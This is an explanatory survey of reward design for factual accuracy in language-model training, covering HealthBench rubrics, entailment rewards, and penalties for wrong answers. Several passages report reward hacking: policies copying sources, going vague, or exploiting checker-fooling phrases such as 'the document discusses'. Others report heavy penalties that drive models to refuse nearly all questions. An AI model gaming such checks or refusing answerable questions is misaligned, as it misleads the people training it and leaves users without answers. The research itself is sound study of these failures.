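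Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 marks that physicians had given to models' answers. The physicians disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion in 22.5% of cases, although usually only two of them had marked each case. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with each other, between 55% and 75% of the time. On another measure, the average of the grader's F1 scores for "met" and "not met" marks, GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the test on a sample of 3,000 answers and got 0.707.

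This makes GPT-4.1 a reasonable substitute for a single physician, but a single physician's grades are a noisy standard. The figures also cover only 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations, whereas 85% of the criteria in the rubrics that *Does the Citation Matter?* used were specific to one conversation. Those may be easier to grade, since checking for a named drug takes less judgment than deciding whether an answer is suitably cautious.

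Wording the criteria better would probably do little to reduce disagreement among physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the choice of criterion explained at most 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. The physicians agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers but disagreed about borderline ones. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect.

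HealthBench no longer separates the best models well. In OpenAI's earlier results, GPT-4o scored 32.0% and o3, a reasoning model from 2025, scored 59.8%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, a far more capable model from September 2026, scored 56.9%, or 58.3% after adjusting for length. The test conditions may have differed, but OpenAI thinks HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" and recommends a newer test, HealthBench Professional, which consists of clinicians' requests.

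GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7% on the newer test after the length adjustment. Becker's Physician Leadership reported in *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* that physicians' answers scored 43.7% when OpenAI launched the test, even with unlimited time and internet access. Either the models write better answers than physicians, or the rubrics reward a thoroughness that physicians don't think necessary. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), a separate panel of physicians rated answers by GPT-5.5 Instant above physician-written ones, which supports the first explanation, though OpenAI ran the comparison on its own model.

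The length adjustment resembles TREC's character allowance. OpenAI uses it because longer answers have more opportunities to meet positive criteria. On HealthBench, an answer loses 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and a shorter answer gains points at the same rate. On HealthBench Professional, the rate is 1.47 points per 500 characters.

### Good answers that nobody expected

*GAPS* (2025) argues that HealthBench's physician-written rubrics lack a clear rationale for how criteria were chosen and weighted, and that nothing links the criteria to medical evidence. It proposes generating rubrics from clinical guidelines instead. That should make medical rubrics more consistent, but there are no such guidelines for most requests for a biography or an explanation.

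Model-written rubrics can reproduce mistakes in the question. One science question in Gunjal and colleagues' paper is about how "immulcifiers" (apparently emulsifiers) affect solubility. The reference answer is a single sentence about boric acid and doesn't mention them, but the rubric still has a 4-point criterion for explaining how "immulcifiers" work. A chemist would probably have corrected the word or dropped the criterion.

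Even an accurate rubric can penalize a good answer that its author didn't foresee. One of the medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The reference answer gives 780 milliequivalents as the full correction and about 150 as the starting dose. The rubric lists the starting dose of 150 as an essential criterion and also requires the 780 calculation. A doctor who recommended another defensible starting dose, or reached 150 by a different method, would lose marks.

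The same can happen with Tolland. Suppose she also led the inquiry into another bridge's collapse, and a biography mentioned that instead of her teaching in Glasgow. Many readers would prefer that biography, but it could score at most 0.9, so training would favour the one that mentions Glasgow. This resembles the missing second actor in the *Jungle Book* example, except that no list of the facts worth including in a biography could be complete.

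TREC's assessors reduced the problem by reading the systems' answers before they finalized their lists of nuggets. Some developers now do something similar during training. *EvoRS* (2026) describes methods that generate or update rubrics by comparing answers or examining the policy's current answers. Such an update could have added the inquiry to Tolland's rubric. It could also have added a common mistake, so somebody still has to check that each new criterion is true and worth rewarding.

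### Criteria that accept more than one answer

Careful wording can prevent some of these failures at the outset:

| Situation | Narrow criterion | Broader criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Several facts would do | "Mentions that she taught in Glasgow" | "Accurately describes something she did after 1974" |
| Sources conflict | "Gives her birth year as 1931" | "Gives 1931, or gives both reported years and says which source gives which" |
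| The question is incomplete | "Names Sterling Holloway" | "Matches an actor to the correct film, or asks which film the person means" |

The broader criteria are fairer but harder to apply. A program can search for "Glasgow", but the grader needs evidence to judge whether a description of Tolland's later career is accurate.

A rubric can also give credit for admitting uncertainty. Suppose the right year for the medal earns 1 point, saying that the year is uncertain earns 0.3, leaving it out earns nothing and a wrong year loses 0.5. If p is the probability that the model's year is right, giving it has an expected value of p − 0.5 × (1 − p), which exceeds 0.3 only when p is above about 53%. Without the credit for uncertainty, the model should give a year whenever p is above 33%. The credit must apply only when the answer gives no year. Otherwise, the model could gain 0.3 points by adding "I'm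 not certain" to every date.

OpenAI's physicians assess whether health answers explain uncertainty and are appropriately cautious, and they seem able to grade this fairly consistently. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed in 19.2% of cases about criteria on hedging, the lowest rate, and in 30.0% about criteria on seeking more context, the highest. A reward for asking a clarifying question may therefore be noisier than a reward for admitting doubt.

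## Testing whether a source entails the answer

When the task is to summarize a document or answer a question about it, the document itself provides the evidence. Some researchers therefore check whether the document entails the answer instead of whether the answer is true. Many different summaries of one article can earn full marks, because a summary passes if the article entails it. This test doesn't require a rubric, a reference summary or a web search.

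Avoiding reference summaries helps when they are bad. XSum, a collection of about 200,000 BBC news articles, treats each article's opening sentence as a summary of the rest. These opening sentences often include details that appear nowhere else in the article, and the rest of the article entails only about 20% of the sentences. A model trained to imitate them also learns to add unsupported details.

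### From probability to reward

An entailment classifier estimates the probability that one text, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. It is trained on pairs of texts that people have labelled. Here the premise is the source and the hypothesis is the answer. If the source says that Tolland designed a suspension bridge that opened in 1968, "Tolland designed a bridge" should get a probability near 1 and "her bridge opened in 1971" a probability near 0. "Tolland was proud of her bridge" should also score low, because the source neither supports nor contradicts it. Some classifiers have a third output, "neutral", for such cases.

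The reward can be the probability itself, 1 or 0 depending on whether the probability passes a threshold, or the logarithm of the probability. The logarithm is about −0.01 for a probability of 0.99, −0.7 for 0.5 and −4.6 for 0.01, so it penalizes clear failures much more than uncertain cases.

A general language model can replace the classifier. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) asks a model whether the context supports the answer, "regardless of whether it seems right or wrong", and uses the probability of "YES" as a reward.

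### Whole answers, sentences and claims

A grader can test the whole answer at once, or test each sentence and average the results, as *PrefixNLI* (2025) does when scoring summaries. It can also split the answer into claims and test each one.

Suppose the source is a short article that states only the ten facts about Tolland, and the checker makes no mistakes. Suppose also that the detailed answer has four sentences, with its two wrong dates in different sentences, and that every sentence of the padded answer mentions some other bridge.

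| Answer | Whole answer | Sentence average | Claim average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Short | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vague | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Padded | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |

The padded answer does badly because the article doesn't mention the Golden Gate Bridge. If the source were a long history of suspension bridges that covered all these facts, the padded answer would score 1 in every column. The vague answer gets full marks with either source.

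Testing the whole answer takes one call to the classifier and can in principle catch a false connection between two sentences, but the result doesn't show where the error is. Averaging sentence scores gives partial credit, but it also rewards sentences with no content. For example, a grading prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026) tells the judge to label a connective such as "In summary" as faithful. Adding four such sentences to the detailed answer would raise its average from 0.5 to 0.75.

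### Training a summarizer on entailment

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, ran the founding experiment. They started with an 11-billion-parameter model that had learned to imitate XSum's summaries, and had a classifier of the same size compare each new summary with its article. The total reward for a summary was

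(1 − α) × log(probability of entailment) + α × log(original model's probability of the summary ÷ policy's probability of it)

The second term is the KL penalty. By Lambert's formula, the best policy multiplies the original model's probability for each summary by the entailment probability raised to the power (1 − α) ÷ α, then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. The two values of α tested, 0.1 and 0.2, give powers of 9 and 4. Relative to a summary that is certainly entailed, one with an entailment probability of 0.5 would therefore become 512 times less likely under the lighter penalty (α = 0.1) and 16 times less likely under the heavier one (α = 0.2).

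Two of the baselines used the same classifier without reinforcement learning. One was trained only on the 60% of XSum's summaries that the classifier accepted. The other was trained on all of them, each labelled as accepted or not, and was then given the "accepted" label when generating summaries. Comparing against these baselines tests whether reinforcement learning adds anything to the classifier.

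For 100 articles, three people then judged whether the article supported each summary, and whether the summary covered the important points (salience) and was concise. They answered "no" for even a slight flaw.

| Summaries | Entailed, by the classifier (%) | Supported, by people (%) | Salient (%) | Concise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.9 | 27.3 | 61.6 | 35.0 |
| Imitating accepted summaries only | 74.5 | 31.3 | 61.3 | 34.3 |
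| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.2 | 83.2 | 39.0 | 70.6 | 45.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.1 | 94.7 | 56.6 | 78.0 | 61.0 |
| XSum's own summaries | – | 23.6 | 62.6 | 30.3 |

The model with the lighter penalty doubled the share of supported summaries, and people found its summaries more salient and more concise. It also sampled words more randomly during training, so α may not explain the whole difference between the two versions. The labelled baseline, which people didn't rate, reached 71.6% on the classifier's measure. A smaller model trained with the entailment reward scored 38.3% on support, compared with 28.3% for CLIFF, an earlier method that teaches a model to tell good summaries from corrupted ones.

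This is good evidence that an entailment reward can improve accuracy without making summaries less useful. But XSum's summaries are only one sentence, which leaves little room for padding or for copying long passages. The new summaries were also shorter, at about 18 words instead of 22. Roit and colleagues examined 60 changes that altered the classifier's output during training with the heavier penalty. In 27 the model had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had replaced a detail with something broader, such as "landed in Florida" with "returned to Earth". A model with only 220 million parameters cut its summaries to half the length of XSum's.

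The classifier also accepted 94.7% of the summaries, while human raters accepted 56.6%. Most of the remaining errors were added names, numbers, places or job titles. One summary called a man the Irish ambassador, though the article didn't give his job. He was indeed an ambassador, and Roit and colleagues suspect that the classifier accepts such details because it has already learned them.

### Rewards that also test usefulness

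Later rewards for summaries and document-based answers often check the text against the source and also test whether it is useful. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, have the model write a long answer and a short one. They then hide the source and test whether the model can still produce the correct short answer from its long answer alone. Rewarding only the short answer had led the model to copy phrases from the source and lose the ability to write long answers. The new test requires the long answer to contain the needed fact but doesn't check its other claims, so an otherwise inaccurate answer could still pass.

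*SUMONE* (2026) tests more of the content. A model tries to rebuild hidden parts of the source from the summary, and a judge measures the precision and recall of the rebuilt text. The reward is the average of precision plus recall over the hidden parts, minus a penalty for length. A vague summary should do badly, because the model can't recover "1968" from "the 1960s". *MaxIM* (2026), which trains a model to keep a running summary, gives more weight to whether the summary contains enough information than to whether it is consistent with the source.

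Other designs tie the answer more closely to its evidence. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) rewards a correct medical answer only if the explanation passes a faithfulness test, which checks each claim against its cited sources. In *CTRL-RAG*, Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) use the model's own probabilities to reward answers that depend on the retrieved documents. They warn that a model judging itself without outside feedback can reinforce its own errors, so they combine this reward with an external signal.

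### Checking each step of the reasoning

An entailment test can also grade the reasoning a model writes before its answer. In *GRACE* (2026), rewarding only the final answer improved a 1.7-billion-parameter model's answers but lowered the faithfulness of its reasoning from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a reward for faithful steps improved both.

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, score each sentence of the reasoning +1 if the evidence entails it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 if it does neither. Remarks such as "Wait" score 0. The reward is

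(1 if the final answer is right, otherwise 0) + average sentence score

A correct answer with sentence scores of +1, +1, 0 and −1 therefore earns 1.25. Li and Ng also adjust GRPO's advantage for individual sentences. If an answer has a positive advantage, they reverse the sign for any sentence that contradicts the evidence, so training makes that sentence less likely. If an answer has a negative advantage, they reverse the sign for any entailed sentence, so training makes it more likely.

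After training on 2,000 factual questions and about 8,000 mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave truthful answers to 58.4% of TruthfulQA's questions, up from 38.2%. It also did better than a model trained on the same data with ordinary GRPO.

*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) uses the checker to find the first unfaithful sentence in the model's reasoning. It removes that sentence and everything after it, then has the model continue from what remains.

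Because one sentence can mix right and wrong facts, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *FARCA*, check individual claims and apply each result only to the words that express the claim. They also estimate how far to trust each verdict by removing the most relevant sentence from the evidence and running the checker again. If the score hardly changes, the verdict probably didn't depend on the evidence, and it gets less weight:

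weight = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(change − 0.16) ÷ 0.2))

Scores run from −1 to 1. If removing the evidence lowers a claim's score from 0.8 to −0.6, the weight is almost 1. If the score falls only to 0.76, the weight is 0.35.

Xie and colleagues also tested Li and Ng's method on two 3-billion-parameter models, with less encouraging results. On TruthfulQA, the Qwen model scored 35.5% with Li and Ng's method, 42.6% with ordinary GRPO on the same data, and 45.4% with the new method. Li and Ng's method scored below ordinary GRPO on all four tests of factual accuracy with the Qwen model and on three of the four with the Llama model. The smaller models may explain the difference, but these results cast doubt on the benefit of scoring whole sentences.

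The case for the new method is stronger, but the method also raised the Qwen model's score on a mathematics test by ten points over ordinary GRPO, even though the mathematics problems had no factual reward. Something other than better fact-checking may have contributed to its gains.

### Turning away thin answers first

An answer with little useful information can still be fully grounded in a document, so some benchmarks test for usefulness before grounding. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced one such benchmark, FACTS Grounding, in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*. It contains 1,719 requests, each with a document. Three language models first judge whether the answer addresses the request. If all three judge that it doesn't, the answer counts as inaccurate. The same models then judge the answer against the document and fail it if any claim is unsupported.

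In one example, the question is why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. The answer "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is grounded but gives no reason, so it should fail the first test.

This first test lowered models' scores by 1 to 5 percentage points and moved the leading model into second place. Better judges would probably have made the effect larger. On a separate set of human-labelled answers, each judge appears to have missed 63% to 81% of those that didn't address the request, and requiring all three to agree before rejecting an answer lets even more through. The judges also passed 32% to 56% of the ungrounded answers. A leaderboard can tolerate such errors if they affect all models similarly. If the same test were used as a training reward, a policy could learn to write answers with as little substance as the judges will accept.

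*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a second version of the benchmark with better judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score in December 2025, at 74.2%. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, scored 69.0%, so greater general ability doesn't guarantee better grounding.

### How easily the checkers go wrong

An entailment reward is only as good as its checker. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, examined six:

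- QuestEval, which is based on answering questions about the texts
- SummaC-Conv, which is based on entailment scores
- UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, which are models trained to compare a text with its source
- GPT-4o-mini, a general language model prompted to rate consistency

They first trained a small network to predict human verdicts from surface features such as word overlap. They called a summary easy if the network was confidently right about it and hard if the network was confidently wrong. All six checkers did worse on hard summaries than on easy ones, with sharp drops for QuestEval and SummaC-Conv. This suggests that the checkers partly rely on the same surface features.

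Next they compared real corrections with edits that shouldn't matter. QuestEval's scores didn't meaningfully improve when people corrected a summary's errors. For every other checker except GPT-4o-mini, scores rose a lot when the researchers left the errors in and added random sentences from the source, often as much as when the errors were fixed. UniEval's and MiniCheck's scores also tended to fall when a sentence was reworded with a "not" but kept the same meaning.

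Ramprasad and Wallace looked for phrases that were common in high-scoring summaries and chose the fragment "the document discusses". They also tested a sentence asserting that the summary agreed with the document. On SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, these phrases alone scored more than 0.2 higher than the real summaries. Adding them to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting its errors. The gains were often larger than the score difference between summaries by strong and weak models.

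The researchers had to search for these phrases, but a policy could discover them by trial and error during training. A KL penalty might not prevent this, because "the document discusses" is an ordinary phrase in summaries.

GPT-4o-mini's scores barely changed, which makes a prompted language model the best of the six for this purpose. But it sometimes relied on its own knowledge. In one test, the researchers gave it Wikipedia articles altered to state falsehoods, each with one summary that matched the article and another that was true but unsupported. It scored the unsupported summary higher in about 3% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the article was true. It also separated supported from unsupported summaries less clearly. Such errors were rare, but they would matter most for fiction and recently changed facts, where the source correctly differs from what the model learned.

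### Copying and generality

Even with a perfect checker, a model could score well without learning to write accurately. One way is to copy the source, since a text entails its own sentences. *GenerationPrograms* (2025) found that summaries made of extracts had the highest faithfulness scores, while summaries in new words were closer to the reference answers.

The effect on training can be severe. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied models that answer questions from retrieved passages, with the share of supported sentences as the reward. If ρ is the share of sentences that are copied, the reward is

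support rate of the model's own sentences + ρ × (support rate of copied sentences − support rate of its own sentences)

Before training, sentences the models wrote themselves were 2.3 to 4.4 times as likely to be unsupported as sentences they copied, so copying more raised the reward. The table shows what a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model learned. An empty sentence follows from the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

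| Training | Reward (%) | Copied text (%) | Words per answer | Empty sentences (%) | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 73.5 | 21.5 | 6.1 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 98.9 | 72.8 | 13.7 | 18.1 | 0.0 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 14.7 |
| GRPO with a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8 | 36.9 | 67.4 | 64.5 |

The KL penalty stopped the increase in copying, but refusals more than doubled. The penalty for copying made the model refuse most questions. In each case the reward rose while the answers became less useful.

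Pham and colleagues instead give credit to a sentence only if it isn't copied, doesn't follow from the question alone and is supported by the passages. They compare each sentence with all the others sampled for the same question, so a copied sentence gets no credit for being in a good answer. Across four models and five sets of questions, the median error rate in the models' own sentences fell by 38%, and the median number of supported ones rose by 46%.

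The count of supported sentences came from a version of MiniCheck, one of the checkers that Ramprasad and Wallace could fool. But human annotators also found an improvement in one of the models, whose share of unsupported sentences fell from 33.2% to 24.8%. However, the models became less willing to refuse when the passages didn't contain the answer. A close paraphrase also counts as the model's own sentence, although the models usually wrote fewer close paraphrases after training.

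The other way to score well is to be vague, because vague claims are as safe under an entailment reward as under a reward for truth. The test for empty sentences doesn't prevent this. For example, a request for Tolland's biography doesn't entail that she worked on several structures, so a sentence saying only that would earn credit if the passages supported it. A reward needs a separate measure of content, such as how well a reader could reconstruct the source from the answer.

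### When the source is wrong

An answer can follow from a source and still be false. If an article wrongly says that Tolland's bridge opened in 1971, an entailment reward favours 1971 and penalizes the correct answer, 1968. Si and colleagues deliberately train models to follow false sources by including invented passages that contradict common knowledge and rewarding answers that agree with them. That is reasonable for a summary, because the person asked what the document says. It is riskier for a search assistant, whose users usually want to know what is true and may never see the page it relied on.

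A careful answer, such as "According to the article, the bridge opened in 1971", is accurate even if the article has the year wrong. But an entailment reward scores it no higher than the bare claim that the bridge opened in 1971.

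## Rewarding a less specific answer when the model is unsure

A model writing about Agnes Tolland may be sure that she was born in the 1930s but unsure of the year. It can guess "1931", leave the date out or say "the 1930s". The decade serves most readers best because it gives them the information the model is sure of without adding a guess. But a reward that depends only on truth favours the decade even when the model is sure of the year. Some researchers therefore want a reward that favours the year when the model is sure of it and the decade when it isn't.

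Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, trace the problem to research on human judgement, including a 1995 paper by Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster on "graininess", meaning how fine or coarse an estimate is. A coarser estimate is more likely to be right but gives the listener less information, which Yaniv and Foster called an accuracy-informativeness trade-off. According to Gong and colleagues, people handle this trade-off by starting with the facts they are surest of and adding less certain details only when someone asks.

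People also hedge, but "probably March 10, 1879" doesn't show whether the doubt concerns the day, the month or the year, as Ellinger and Groh (2026) point out in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*. Answering "in 1879" instead shows that the speaker is confident of the year but not of the month or day.

### The worth of a detail and the cost of an error

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.6 to its best guess at Tolland's birth year, 0.9 to the decade and 0.99 to the century. The designer decides that a correct year is worth 1, a correct decade 0.6 and a correct century 0.1, and subtracts a fixed cost for a wrong answer:

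expected reward = probability of being right × worth − probability of being wrong × cost

| Answer | All true answers worth 1, cost 0 | Graded worth, cost 0 | Graded worth, cost 1 | Graded worth, cost 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −3.00 |
| Decade | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.44 | −0.36 |
| Century | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If every true answer earns the same reward, the model does best by naming the century, and penalizing errors increases that answer's advantage. If more specific true answers earn more, naming the year is best by a small margin when the penalty for an error is below 0.2. The decade is best between 0.2 and 4.9, and the century is best between 4.9 and 9.9. Above 9.9, the model does best by giving no answer.

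The reward for a correct decade matters as much as the penalty for a wrong answer. If the reward were 0.3 and the penalty 1, giving the year would still have the higher expected score, 0.20 to 0.17. If the reward were 0.8, giving the decade would score higher even with no penalty. The designer has to choose both numbers, because no fact about Tolland determines either.

The example also shows that the same answer can be honest from one model and evasive from another. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, a model that is 98% sure of the year can expect to score 0.96 by giving the year and at most 0.6 by giving the decade. If that model still says "the 1930s", it is being evasive, because it could have given the year.

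### When the only alternative is silence

"I don't know" is the least specific answer possible, and it can't be wrong because it rules nothing out. If a model can only say that or give one specific answer, the trade-off between being specific and being correct is reduced to whether to guess.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Yes-or-no grading gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined worked this way, and the tenth gave only partial credit for abstaining. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests therefore encourage bluffing. When the researchers asked an open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told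 it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A model that knew only that his birthday is in autumn could have given that less specific answer.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating in each question how confident the model must be before it answers. If the threshold is t, a right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t). By the same break-even rule as for a wrong date in a rubric, a guess raises the expected score only if its chance of being right is above t. The penalty rises from 1 at a threshold of 50% to 9 at 90%. The threshold has to be explicit because otherwise a model that guesses readily does best under a light penalty, while one that abstains readily does best under a heavy penalty. If the question states the threshold, one model could in principle score best at every threshold.

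Long answers fit this scheme less well. Kalai and colleagues suggest counting a biography as an error if it contains any falsehood, though they add that it would be natural to consider the number of falsehoods. If any falsehood counts as an error, a model that is 95% sure of each claim and faces a 50% threshold would have to abstain or stop at 13 claims.

Applying the threshold to each claim separately would avoid this, but wouldn't produce the right level of detail. Kalai and colleagues say a model should give the most useful response in which it is at least t confident. For Tolland's birth, that would be the year at a threshold of 50%, the decade at 75% and the century at 95%. The rule is sensible, but the proposed scoring doesn't enforce it. Every right answer earns 1 point, so the century has the highest expected score at any threshold, unless the grader rejects it as too vague.

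### Training with a penalty for wrong answers

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models with GRPO on a three-valued reward: 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. For comparison, they trained other models on a two-valued reward that gave −1 to both wrong answers and abstentions.

When a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the two-valued reward scores them all the same, so the group provides no training signal, while the three-valued reward makes abstention more likely. When a group also contains right answers, an abstention scores above the group's average if the wrong answers outnumber the right ones, which is the same 50% threshold as before.

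The table gives average results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four sets of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents. It omits declined answers, which make up the remainder.

| Training | Documents | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| Two-valued reward | No | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| Three-valued reward | No | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
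| None | Yes | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| Two-valued reward | Yes | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| Three-valued reward | Yes | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

Without documents, the three-valued reward removed about 60% of the wrong answers and lost only one point of accuracy. With documents, it improved accuracy too, but by nearly eight points less than the two-valued reward did. The model presumably declined some questions that it would have guessed correctly. Wei and colleagues emphasize a "truthfulness" score, which is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. Since that score is the average reward, the separate shares are better evidence.

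Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, vary the penalty for wrong answers. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. With no penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and hardly ever abstained. At λ = 1, errors fell below 2%, and the model abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easy ones.

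Heavy penalties made training unstable. At λ = 10, the model declined 97% of the easy puzzles after about 80 training steps, but only 10% by step 300. At λ = 20, it ended up declining everything. A likely reason is that a penalty of 20 makes answering worthwhile only above 95% confidence. A model that starts below that level does best by abstaining, and once it stops answering, it produces no right answers for training to reinforce.

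In a second experiment, on competition mathematics, a light penalty (λ = 1) cut a 4-billion-parameter model's wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.3%, while its right answers fell only from about 89% to 88%. At λ = 10, just 2.8% of its answers were wrong, but it declined to answer 34% of the problems.

Mohamadi and colleagues also tested the assumption behind stated thresholds, that a model will adjust to a penalty given in the question. They gave eleven leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, questions that set a penalty of between 1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the questions wrong, and the size of the penalty made little difference. Newer models may do better. But even a model that the researchers trained on varying stated penalties adjusted only weakly, and it didn't do as well as the models trained for one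 penalty each. Putting thresholds into tests may therefore achieve little until developers find a better way to train models to follow them.

### Paying for partial knowledge

Abstaining discards the decade along with the year. InFact, the method of Cohen and colleagues, keeps the penalty for errors but adds credit for less specific answers. Each training question comes with a ranked list of correct answers, from the most specific (level 1) to the least. The reward is

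- 1 ÷ √j for a correct answer at level j
- 0 for an abstention
- −1 for a wrong answer

Levels 1, 2 and 3 therefore earn 1, 0.71 and 0.58. Before using this reward, the researchers fine-tune the model on its own attempts. If an answer is right but not at the most specific level, they train the model to give an answer one level more specific. If it is wrong, they train the model to say that it doesn't know. They then apply the reward, mostly by turning it into preferences between pairs of answers. They also try reinforcement learning on the smallest model and get similar results.

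Training on 3,000 questions raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GRANOLA QA, a test that accepts answers at several levels of detail, from 61.1% to 74.8%, and its informativeness score from 53.4 to 64.2. On ordinary factual questions, the model mainly learned to abstain. For example, on Natural Questions, which come from Google searches, it got 61.7% of attempted questions right, up from 28.9%, but its correct answers fell from 28.9% to 21.5% of all questions. Losing about a quarter of the right answers is a trade-off, although Cohen and colleagues describe the result as better accuracy and informativeness without one. They also examined 200 of the trained models' mistakes and found that 13% were much longer than the original model's answers. They suspect that the training taught the model to treat length as a sign of informativeness.

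Ellinger and Groh instead build the training answers from what the model's own answers have in common, without using the correct answer. They ask a model the same question, such as when a famous person was born, 20 times and find the most specific value that at least 16 of the answers share. If the answers give different days in 1879, that value is 1879. They then fine-tune the model to give that value directly, or to answer "I don't know" if the answers have too little in common.

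They score the results by how far an answer narrows down the possibilities. For dates, they start from a range of 1,000 years:

worth = log(1,000 years ÷ length of the period named) ÷ log(1,000 years ÷ 1 day)

A correct answer scores 1 for the exact day, 0.54 for the year, 0.36 for the decade and 0.18 for the century. A wrong answer scores −1 at any level of detail. Accuracy on dates rose by 9 to 42 percentage points across four models, and the average score rose for each of them.

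Vaguer answers alone would produce some of that gain, so Ellinger and Groh included a demanding baseline. They reduced the original model's answers to one fixed level of detail, such as the year, and chose whichever level scored best on the test itself. The three smaller models beat this baseline in several cases, which suggests that they had learned when to be vague, not just to be vaguer overall. Ellinger and Groh don't claim the same for the largest model, Gemma 4 31B, in the abstract or summary of results.

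### Rewriting a claim until it is safe

Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, who also worked on Core, broaden an answer after the model has given it:

1. They sample 100 answers to a question from Llama 3 8B and group those that mean the same.
2. They start from the most common answer and add the others in order of similarity, which gives a series of larger and larger sets. If the most common answer to "When did Brexit happen?" is 2020, then 2019 joins before 2016.
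3. For each set, GPT-4o writes a claim that covers the answers in the set and excludes the rest.
4. On half of the test questions, they measure how much of the sample a set must cover for its claims to reach a chosen accuracy. They then apply that setting to the other half.

The fourth step gives a statistical guarantee about average accuracy on similar questions, but not about any one answer. The guarantee held on both SimpleQA and Natural Questions, and accuracy rose as the claims became broader. Jiang and colleagues also report beating GPT-4o's accuracy on SimpleQA with a much smaller model, but the comparison means little because they changed the grading instructions to accept less specific answers.

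They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on about 3,800 of these rewrites and had it revise claims from biographies. Precision rose with the level of confidence they asked for, but a rewrite can become too vague to be useful. In one of their examples, the original claim was that Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994. At a moderate level of confidence, the model wrote that he was born in 1994. At a higher level, it wrote that he was born "on a day that is not a typical or common birthdate". The procedure doesn't distinguish useless rewrites from helpful ones because it assigns no value to the detail that a rewrite loses.

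### Long answers with some shaky claims

In a long answer, one overconfident detail can make an otherwise true claim false. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, give the example of Google's chatbot Bard, which said in a 2023 advertisement that the James Webb Space Telescope took the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. The claim would have been true without the words "very first".

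Their method splits an answer into claims and asks the model how confident it is in each. For every doubtful claim, the model writes a series of broader versions and rates those too. The method keeps the most specific version that passes a chosen level of confidence, or drops the claim if none does. The model then combines the results into a new text. The researchers measured the share of wrong claims against the information the text retained. Across five models and two benchmarks, broadening claims consistently gave a better balance than deleting them, by up to 36%. This is fairly direct evidence that saying "the 1930s" is better than leaving the date out, but the method rewrites finished answers and doesn't train the model.

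Gong and colleagues do train the model, but they train it to leave out facts it is unsure of. A user asks for a biography and states what share of its facts should be correct. The researchers made training examples by having Mistral-7B, a small open model, write biographies and rate each fact as true or false. They then removed the facts it was least confident in until the rest met the target. After fine-tuning the model on about 3,300 of these examples, they tested it on 183 other people. The table shows how often a biography met the target.

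| Target share of correct facts | No target in the request (%) | Target in the request, no training (%) | Target in the request, after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15.9 | 14.8 | 18.7 |
| 90% | 5.5 | 3.8 | 12.6 |
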